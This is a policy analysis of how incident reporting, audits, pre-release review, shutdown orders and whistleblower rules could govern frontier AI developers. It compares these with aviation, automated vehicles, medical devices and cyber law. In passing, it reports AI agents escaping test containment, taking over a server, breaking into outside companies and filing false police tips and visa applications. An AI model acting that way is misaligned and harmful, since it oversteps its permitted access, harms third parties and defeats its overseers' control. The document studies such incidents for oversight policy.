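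AI has an advantage over rail because so few companies train frontier models. A voluntary scheme could cover most of the frontier if perhaps half a dozen of them joined. But a single refusal would leave a large gap, which is a good argument for making at least reports of serious incidents compulsory.

A duty to investigate does not always lead to a published report. Of 269 commercial aviation accidents between 2018 and 2023, only 57% had a published final report, according to a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization that Kolomiiets cites. The paper attributes this to limited capacity and uneven compliance. Aviation has had decades of practice, so a new AI office should not expect to do better without a proper budget.

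### Automated vehicles

Crash reporting for automated vehicles is the closest precedent for frontier AI. In both industries, a few companies run complex software that they update constantly, and the software itself may cause the harm.

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving fully automated driving systems or driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The company therefore does not have to decide whether its software was at fault, which makes this test much easier to apply than California's test for AI.

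NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one. They no longer have to report a driver assistance crash if the only reason it qualified was that a vehicle needed towing. If a crash involving an automated driving system causes only minor property damage, they now have to report it only when the damage exceeds $1,000. They must still report deaths, injuries that need hospital treatment and crashes involving pedestrians. The changes suggest that a regulator can require a broad range of reports at first and narrow the requirement once it knows which reports are useful, though companies had also lobbied for a lighter burden.

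The data cannot show whether the order has made the roads safer. NHTSA does not collect the number of miles each system drives, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road. Companies also differ in how well they can detect crashes. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, and may look more dangerous. An AI developer that monitors its agents carefully could look more dangerous for the same reason.

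A rise in reported incidents is also hard to interpret. CSET notes that reported crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot increased significantly between 2019 and 2023, to more than 736. But the reporting order began in the middle of that period and Tesla sold many more cars, so part of the increase probably did not come from the software becoming less safe.

A company can leave important facts out of its reports under the order, a weakness that matters for AI. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. New York's AI form, which requires only a short and plain statement, would make a similar omission easy.

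Carmakers have also exploited vague rules. Wei and Heim cite research on an earlier NHTSA requirement that manufacturers hand over documents about safety defects. The requirement did not make clear which documents counted, and manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. One later recalled vehicles for the same problem NHTSA had identified.

### Medical devices and missing reports

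Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days of learning of them. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, these compulsory reports make up 90% of the FDA's central database, so the agency would probably know much less without them.

Reporting by medical device manufacturers still misses a lot, because manufacturers can report only the problems they hear about. In 1986 Congress's audit office found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that hospitals were less likely to report the more serious ones. Hospitals had no federal duty to report until Congress gave them one in 1990. The 1% figure is too old to describe the system today, but it shows how badly a regulator can misjudge a problem if it hears only from manufacturers.

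The American AI laws place the reporting duty on the developer, which leaves a similar gap. If a hospital or bank runs an agent built on a frontier model and the agent does something harmful, the hospital or bank would see the damage first and might never tell the developer. A European Commission poll found that consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a public authority 10%. California allows the public to report AI incidents, but the poll suggests that few people will. A duty on large business users would probably bring in more reports, but it would also cover many more companies.

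Voluntary reporting does not reliably fill such gaps. CSET found that healthcare's reliance on it left incidents unreported and produced records that researchers could not compare.

### A cyber reporting duty still waiting to start

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after major attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline. Until then, the government had relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

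In late 2026 the duty had still not begun, because Congress left CISA to decide the details. CISA missed its statutory deadline for the final rule, and in June 2026, more than two years after publishing a draft, it was still holding public meetings about the rule (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The agency sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, 2026, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*). On 10 November the rule was still awaiting review, though CISA had meanwhile added more technical detail to its existing incident form (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

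CIRCIA therefore can't show whether compulsory reporting prevents cyberattacks, but it does show how long rulemaking can delay a reporting duty. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to write and revise the detailed rules for AI incidents, and Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce decide which models it covers. Both arrangements are flexible, but if an AI rule took as long as CIRCIA's, the reporting duty in a law passed in early 2027 would still not be in force in mid-2031, and the models would have changed greatly by then. Congress could reduce this risk by writing into the statute a basic reporting duty that applies until the agency finishes its rule.

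CIRCIA will also add to the many cyber reporting requirements that already exist. Wei and Heim cite a government count of at least 45 across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates. A company that has to describe one attack on several forms has less time to stop it, and officials find it harder to combine the reports.

### Which effect has the best evidence

Of the three effects, better information has the strongest support, though that support is only moderate given Vaaler and Greenwood's results. Kesari's estimates are largest where a notice reaches somebody who can act on it quickly, and the mechanism is simple and plausible. The evidence on deterrence through publicity is mixed. It seems to work for restaurants and polluters, but studies of data breaches have conflicting results. Learning across companies has the weakest statistical evidence, although it may well be the most valuable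 effect in aviation. It is hard to measure because a lesson spreads to the whole industry at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

The order of importance could be different for AI. Anthropic's July search is a clear example of one company learning from another, but it is only one example, and it followed a public disclosure rather than a confidential report.

Older industries also have far more events to learn from. Thousands of airliners share a few designs, so investigators can learn a lot about the others from a fault in one aircraft. A frontier developer may replace its model within months, and lessons about the old model's behaviour could then stop applying. Lessons about the systems around the model should last longer, because an exposed credential or a badly isolated test environment is dangerous whichever model encounters it.

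The small number of serious AI incidents will also make any law hard to evaluate. Suppose developers have ten serious incidents a year, and a new law prevents 6% of them, about the effect that Romanosky and colleagues found. The law would prevent one incident every 20 months, while chance alone would typically move the yearly total up or down by about three. Even if nothing else changed, researchers would need more than 200 years of data from both before and after the law to be reasonably confident that it had an effect. If the law halved the number of incidents, they would need about two and a half years from each period. Legislators are therefore unlikely ever to get good statistical proof that a modestly useful AI reporting law works, and the lack of proof would not show that the law had failed.

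Incident reports would be somewhat more useful if they also stated how much activity they cover. Kolomiiets assembled records of 279,485 aviation occurrences but warns that they cannot give accident rates on their own because they do not include the number of flights. Crash reports for automated vehicles have the same defect. Anthropic did give a total in July, when it described three incidents and disclosed that it had searched 141,006 test runs to find them. An AI reporting form could include a field for every developer to state how many test runs it searched.

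## Audits, release conditions and powers to halt a model

A reporting duty leaves the developer in charge of what happens next. On 5 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken control of an internal server, and two days later it resumed its tests. Even if a law had required OpenAI to report the discovery, no outsider would have had a clear power to stop it from resuming the tests. Four further controls would give outsiders more influence. From least to most binding, they are regular reports on internal use, independent audits, government access to a model before release, and the power to halt a model.

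### Reports on internal use

California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set in writing. Illinois will also require developers to submit catastrophic risk assessments to state officials, according to DLA Piper (2026).

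Unlike incident reports, developers must submit these summaries even when nothing has gone wrong. This matters because developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else sees them. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the state might never have learned of it through the rules on public releases. The duty also adds little work, since the developer only has to summarise what it has already done.

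The main objection is that the summaries will be too slow and too bland to help. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet. A summary covering April to June would have reached California in early July at the earliest, a few days before the breach, and might not have mentioned what staff saw in May. A developer that does no assessments would also have no results to report.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would fix part of this. It contains the core of their longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Every three months, large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of "an assessment" of internal-use risks, which seems to require them to carry one out. They could change the schedule only with a federal official's agreement. An outside organisation would also examine internal use at the largest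 companies. This would help more than a longer summary, because the organisation could ask about things the developer had not thought worth mentioning.

### Audits against the developer's own promises

From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its published safety framework. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, but may impose security and confidentiality rules.

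Suppose a framework promises that the developer will test every new model's hacking ability in an isolated environment, and that a named executive will approve each release. An auditor could inspect the test machines' network settings, compare each release's approval date with its release date, and ask engineers whether anyone had skipped a test. A regulator that receives only the framework and occasional incident reports cannot make these checks. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. The outside review of the Hugging Face breach showed that this kind of access can be very productive.

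The FRONTIER Act would create a similar annual audit nationwide. The auditor would have access to records, systems and staff, though the developer could require on-site review and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report would cover any material departures from the framework, the developer's internal controls, and the audit's methods. The developer would have 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

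The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the standard. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. If a framework never promised to keep hacking tests off the internet, a developer could connect the test machines to it and still pass. An audit may even make frameworks worse, because a company that expects its promises to be checked has a reason to make fewer.

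Supporters can reply that a law can set minimum requirements for frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write them. This helps only if officials know what to require. Audits have a similar problem. Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but few standards or practices for frontier AI are generally accepted yet.

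### Judging whether the safeguards are good enough

An auditor could instead judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, whatever the developer promised. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the FRONTIER Act would require such audits only for very large developers. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations" to conduct them.

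| Scheme | Whom it covers | What the outsider judges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Law; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Bill |
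| FRONTIER Act, verification | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Adequacy of the safeguards | Bill |
| California, SB 813 | Anyone who volunteers | Safety of an AI system or model | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Under the FRONTIER Act, verification would work as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier reports on the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. The report goes to the government and the developer simultaneously.
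2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it will do about any recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the government a summary that includes the verifier's opinion.

If the verifier decides at any point that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The government could also order an extra assessment after an incident. The report should go to the developer and the government at the same time, because a developer that saw it first might press for gentler wording.

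The standard of adequacy is much less convincing. A developer passes if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. If a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 0.5%. No existing test can distinguish a risk of 0.2% from one of 1%, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether the model passes. The formula also allows more danger from more useful models. If the benefits were $1 trillion, a risk of almost 10% would pass, which few members of the public would accept.

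A verifier could work around this by looking for specific weaknesses, such as a monitor that fails to detect a simulated attack. Good verifiers would probably do so, but then Congress might as well write the standard that way.

California has chosen a voluntary system of independent assessment. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets up a system for recognising verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 813's verifiers as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. Safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it the first AI safety law of its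 kind in the nation, while WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) cites earlier examples in Connecticut and Virginia.

Neither California law requires a frontier developer to undergo an assessment. Careful companies will probably be the first to volunteer for one, and the companies that most need one may not volunteer at all. The laws could still help prepare for a compulsory system, since they give auditors a reason to enter the business and give the state practice in telling good auditors from bad ones.

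### Whether auditors can be independent

The FRONTIER Act would forbid the annual auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and would ban payments that depend on the audit's results. But the developer would still choose the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year would have a reason to be lenient.

Good experimental evidence that auditors' independence matters comes from a very different industry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues studied pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, plants chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others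 recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

An AI safety audit involves more judgement than a pollution reading, which makes leniency harder to detect. Perhaps only five companies would count as very large under the FRONTIER Act, so a verifier that offended one might lose a fifth of its possible customers. Legislators could copy the Gujarat design by having an agency assign auditors from a licensed list and collect the fees. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act does this.

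The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on licensing instead. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from all lawsuits over a catastrophe except those for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without that protection, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. However, the protection makes the system depend on officials being willing to revoke licences, which would be hard if there were only two or three verifiers.

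The shortage of auditors therefore threatens their independence as well as their capacity. Legislators have mostly responded by delaying audit requirements. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty would start at least a year after the government had licensed a verifier able to take clients. Congress's audit office would then report every year on how many verifiers there were and how independent they were. A delay gives the profession time to grow, but auditors need customers before they hire, so a firm date like the one in Illinois may do more to create the profession than an open-ended delay.

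### Access before release

Mollenkamp reported that President Trump's June 2026 executive order on voluntary federal reviews lets companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Reviewing models before release has two advantages over waiting for reports. Government testers may know things that a developer does not, such as which details about nuclear weapons are secret, so they can recognise a dangerous answer that the developer would miss. Some releases are also irreversible, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and no later report or order will get the copies back.

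The government soon went beyond voluntary review. The Commerce Department's export controls of 12 June forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

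Keeping the criteria secret is a bad way to run a release condition. A developer that doesn't know the criteria cannot prepare to meet them, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors equally. Published criteria with a fixed time limit would answer most of these objections, which are to secrecy rather than to release conditions themselves.

More fundamentally, a release condition applies too late to prevent harm during internal testing. Every incident in the earlier account of 2026 happened while someone was training, testing or internally using a model. OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to run its hacking tests, and the research prototype would never have come up for review. Some of the other models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, were already public. A waiting period could even slightly increase the risk if the developer used the extra month to run more tests in a badly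 isolated environment. Government testing carries the same risk, since the agents that targeted strangers in AISI's July exercise were taking a test that a government had set up.

One answer is to apply the condition earlier, requiring a developer to show that its containment works before it tests or uses a dangerous model internally. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the act, wanted to add rules on containment after the Hugging Face breach. An outsider could approve the environment once and check it again after any major change. Nobody could approve every run, since Anthropic alone had 141,006 in its July search. Checking containment is also far easier than deciding whether a model is safe for the public.

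### From a shutdown switch to a shutdown order

A law can require developers to be able to shut a model down, or it can let an official order them to shut it down. California's SB 1047 took the first approach. Before training a model that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down promptly. The duty would have covered copies the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

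After the Hugging Face breach, two House bills dated 23 July 2026 proposed letting the federal government order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would combine this power with a duty like SB 1047's. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical capacity to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

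The FRONTIER Act gives the power to the Secretary of Commerce and describes it in far more detail. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California does. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets out these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
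2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has the burden of showing adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires written findings and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
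5. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it, or once the danger has passed.

An order could switch a model off completely, or apply only to certain users or purposes, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. It would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it stated otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making small changes and renaming the model. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

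The bill had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committees that summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

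### Too much discretion, or too little?

The case for a halt power is that developers may not stop on their own. A developer that discovers its model is dangerous may lose billions of dollars by stopping, while most of the possible victims are strangers, so even a conscientious company might persuade itself to continue. A fine after the event is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that could bankrupt the company anyway, because the company cannot pay more than it has.

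Critics can fairly object that the FRONTIER Act would give one political appointee power over some of the most valuable products in the world. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the hearing would not be very independent. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days before the developer could bring an ordinary appeal, and the final order would normally stay in force during the appeal. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company or help its rival could do a lot of damage in that time.

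The government has already forced two models off the market for 19 days without the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order restricting a model and the conditions for lifting it, and send a copy to Congress within three days. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Somebody who fears arbitrary shutdowns therefore has a reason to support the bill. However, officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

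It is equally possible that the Secretary would never use the power, since the bill allows an order but does not require one. Only the verifiers of very large developers must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, so a smaller frontier developer could have a dangerous model that no one is required to refer. The office that receives the reports might also be weak. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes this criticism, and the bill does leave a lot open. It provides for an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary and for fees to cover the cost of registration, but not for a wider budget. An official with few staff would probably either defer to the developer or overreact.

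### The cost to useful work

A stronger argument against all these controls than the one about discretion is that delay also harms people. Hospitals, scientists and security teams use frontier models, and a model that finds software flaws helps defenders only once they have it. If every model waited 30 days for review, progress might not slow much, because developers could keep working on the next one, but users would always be a month behind. That is a real loss when the technology advances this quickly, and it would affect everyone, including users of the great majority of models that turn out to be harmless.

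Immature tests increase the loss from delayed releases. Suppose that 10 of 200 new models are dangerous, and that a review catches eight of them but wrongly flags one harmless model in ten. Officials would hold back 27 models, 19 of them harmless, and two dangerous ones would still get through. Delaying 19 harmless models for a few weeks is reasonable if the dangerous ones could kill thousands of people, but not if they would only send some embarrassing emails. Nobody knows the real numbers, which is a reason not to let a single test decide whether a model is released. Errors do less harm in an audit because its usual result is a list of things to fix.

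The controls might also favour large firms. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million. Over three years, that would be 1.5% of AI spending for a developer that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, but 0.15% for one that spent $10 billion. Both shares are small, so fixed costs are a weak objection to audits at these thresholds. Delay is a stronger objection, because a young company with one product has nothing else to sell while it waits, and scarce auditors may prefer their biggest clients.

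Exempting smaller developers creates the opposite problem. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law would not apply to those models until Congress amended it. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 would then apply to this bill too.

These controls impose such different burdens that it makes little sense to accept or reject them together. A quarterly summary is almost no burden. An audit requires money and staff time but need not delay a release. A compulsory waiting period affects every model, while a halt order severely affects only the model that officials single out. In late September, senior executives of leading AI companies met Trump to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. That approach would avoid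 all of these burdens, but the company alone would decide whether to restart a suspicious test.

### What each control could have prevented in 2026

The table gives a judgement on whether each control could have prevented the known incidents had it been in force. "Disclosure" here means a duty to promptly report near misses and unauthorised internet access, which is broader than the duty under any current American law.

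| Event | Disclosure | Audit | Release condition | Halt power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Possibly | Possibly | No | Possibly, but only with an earlier report |
| Claude models break into three companies | Not the earliest | Possibly | No | No |
| Agents in AISI's test target outsiders | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Claude files a false police tip and visa applications | Perhaps the August applications | Unlikely | No | No |

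Disclosure alone had the best chance of helping at AISI, which might have reconsidered its open internet access if it had heard about OpenAI's problems in May and June. None of the stricter controls would have helped there, because the audits and halt orders apply to developers and AISI is a government tester.

An audit would most likely have caught the mistake at Anthropic, which believed its test machines were offline and so knew of nothing to disclose. An outsider who tried to reach the internet from one of those machines would have found the mistake in minutes. But an annual auditor might have come at the wrong time or checked only the paperwork. Audits would probably have missed the false police tip and the visa forms altogether, because they concern catastrophic risk and a fake tip is far less serious.

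The Hugging Face breach is the one case where a power to halt a model might have mattered, because OpenAI knew something was wrong and still resumed its tests. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours, whereas California requires such a report only if someone is killed or injured. If the takeover of the server on 5 July counted as loss of control, OpenAI's report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An official could then have asked OpenAI why it had resumed the tests.

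It is doubtful that the official could have ordered a halt. It was alarming that agents took over an internal server and passed each other messages, but it would have been hard to show that they were about to cause $1 billion in damage. A narrower power would fit this case better. After a serious loss of control, the law could bar a developer from restarting the same tests until an outsider had checked the fix. The restriction would end when the fix passed, so it would disrupt the developer far less than a general halt, and nobody would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The check would have had to be thorough, because OpenAI's own fix had not been enough.

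## Whether the duties can be enforced

A legal duty changes what a developer does only if somebody can detect a breach and penalise the developer for it. Sceptics doubt that governments can do either, and some of their doubts are justified.

### Incidents that never leave the company

In July 2026, KQED asked how often frontier models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it, and concluded that nobody in the California or federal government could answer. California's lawsuit against OpenAI that November provided a partial answer. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

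Hidden incidents can still come out in several ways:

| Source | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | The attack leaves signs they can see | They notice nothing, or the agents never leave the developer's network |
| Employees | Somebody saw the incident and will talk | They fear for their jobs |
| Other developers and researchers | The agents leave traces on public websites | The traces are private |
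| Auditors | They can look at systems as well as documents | They come at the wrong time |
| Logs | The developer kept them and investigators can get them | The developer deletes them or resists handing them over |

Enforcing most of these duties depends on luck. Independent researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems, but they could not have used the same approach to discover that agents had taken over a server inside OpenAI.

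Logs are the best evidence, but a regulator may have trouble getting them. California subpoenaed OpenAI, and the complaint alleges that the company responded with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI may have legal grounds for withholding some of the rest. But if a state with subpoena power struggles to get records about a famous incident, it will probably have more trouble getting them for an incident it has never heard of.

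The EU has also set up a complaint form for the public, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The article quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

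### How SB 53 narrowed whistleblower protection

Enforcement depends most on employees when an incident leaves no evidence outside the company. Governor Newsom's expert group recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties who report concerns, and early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members as well as employees. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This excludes most ordinary engineers and all contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

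The amendments also narrowed what an employee may report. Luskin (2025) explains in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that a covered employee may report a danger to the public that arises from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. A catastrophic risk is by definition something that has not happened yet, so the Public Press's comparison table goes a little too far in listing SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. But the employee has to connect the problem to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

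If an engineer who maintained OpenAI's servers had told California in late May that agents were reaching the internet, SB 53 would probably not have protected the engineer, because the job did not include managing catastrophic risk. A colleague on a safety team would have qualified, but would have needed to explain how agents leaving each other messages could lead to a catastrophe. The colleague would have done better to show that OpenAI was breaking its own published framework, if OpenAI had promised in it to keep such agents offline.

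Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower wording, telling the Public Press that if too many people qualified for the protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies' concern for their trade secrets was legitimate. The concern about trade secrets is fair when employees talk to journalists, but it is a weak objection to protecting those who talk only to the state, because SB 53 already keeps such reports out of public-records requests, according to the law firm Sidley.

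The employees who do qualify get several rights. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and update them every month on what the company has done in response. A court can quickly order an employer to stop retaliating, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. But Luskin points out that the statute does not specify back pay or punitive damages, which are typical in whistleblower law. The statute also does not address a threat that William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, described to Congress in 2024: departing staff would lose all their equity in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it.

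Other laws fill part of the gap. California courts let employees sue if an employer fires them for reasons that violate public policy, and Luskin thinks AI employees have significant rights under that rule. New York relies on an existing state law that protects employees who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". This test is much easier to meet because an employee does not have to predict a number of deaths.

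At the federal level, Senator Charles Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who act in good faith. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection, although the longer draft it came from did. The FRONTIER Act would let any employee report an incident through the government's confidential channel, but it would not stop the employer from firing them for it.

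### When hiding an incident pays

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version set the maximum for catastrophic incidents at $10 million, according to the Public Press. The law firm O'Melveny describes the penalties as applying to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers seem to have a duty to report but face no fine under the act if they don't.

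A simple model shows how little a $1 million fine might do. Let *p* be the chance that somebody discovers a hidden incident, *F* the fine, and *C* what it would cost the developer to disclose the incident, in lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. A developer that cares only about money will hide the incident if

*p* × *F* < *C*

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a developer $20 million, and the fine for hiding it is $1 million per violation. For a single violation, hiding the incident is cheaper even if the developer is certain to get caught. A court would have to find at least 20 separate violations before the fines matched the cost of disclosing. If the chance of discovery were only one in ten, the total fine would need to be $200 million.

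This version makes concealment look too attractive, because it assumes that a developer who gets caught pays the fine and nothing else. In fact, discovery also exposes the incident, so the developer faces the lawsuits and lost customers anyway. Hiding the incident then pays only if

*p* × (*C* + *F*) < *C*

With the same $20 million cost of disclosure, the break-even points are:

| Maximum fine | Hiding the incident pays if the chance of discovery is below |
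|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| $1 million, as in SB 53 | 95% |
| $10 million, as in the earlier wording | 67% |
| $600 million, or 3% of $20 billion in yearly turnover | 3% |

The last row uses the EU's maximum fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A fine of that size would deter concealment even if the EU discovered only one in 30 hidden incidents. California's maximum fine makes almost no difference on its own, because it would change a developer's decision only if the developer thought discovery was nearly certain.

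Real developers have other reasons to be honest. People often punish a cover-up more than the original mistake, and a developer that wants to sell to banks and governments needs them to believe what it says. If the chance of discovery is one in four, concealment stops paying once these extra losses reach $59 million. Losses that large seem plausible for a company with billions in revenue, but they would not deter a developer that expects no one to find out.

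Governments can also take measures that cost a developer more than a fine. Stan notes that the Commission may restrict a model's access to the European market, and a California court can order a company to change how it tests its models. Losing the European market for a few months could easily cost a large developer more than any penalty in SB 53.

The model also treats a company as one person making a calculation. The decision to keep quiet may belong to a manager who approved a bad test and wants to keep their job. Fining the company may not deter that manager much, but a colleague with good legal protection for speaking up might.

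### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law in the way it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. This seems to be the first public allegation of a violation, and OpenAI denied it. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which has to adopt a safety plan of its own choice and be honest about it.

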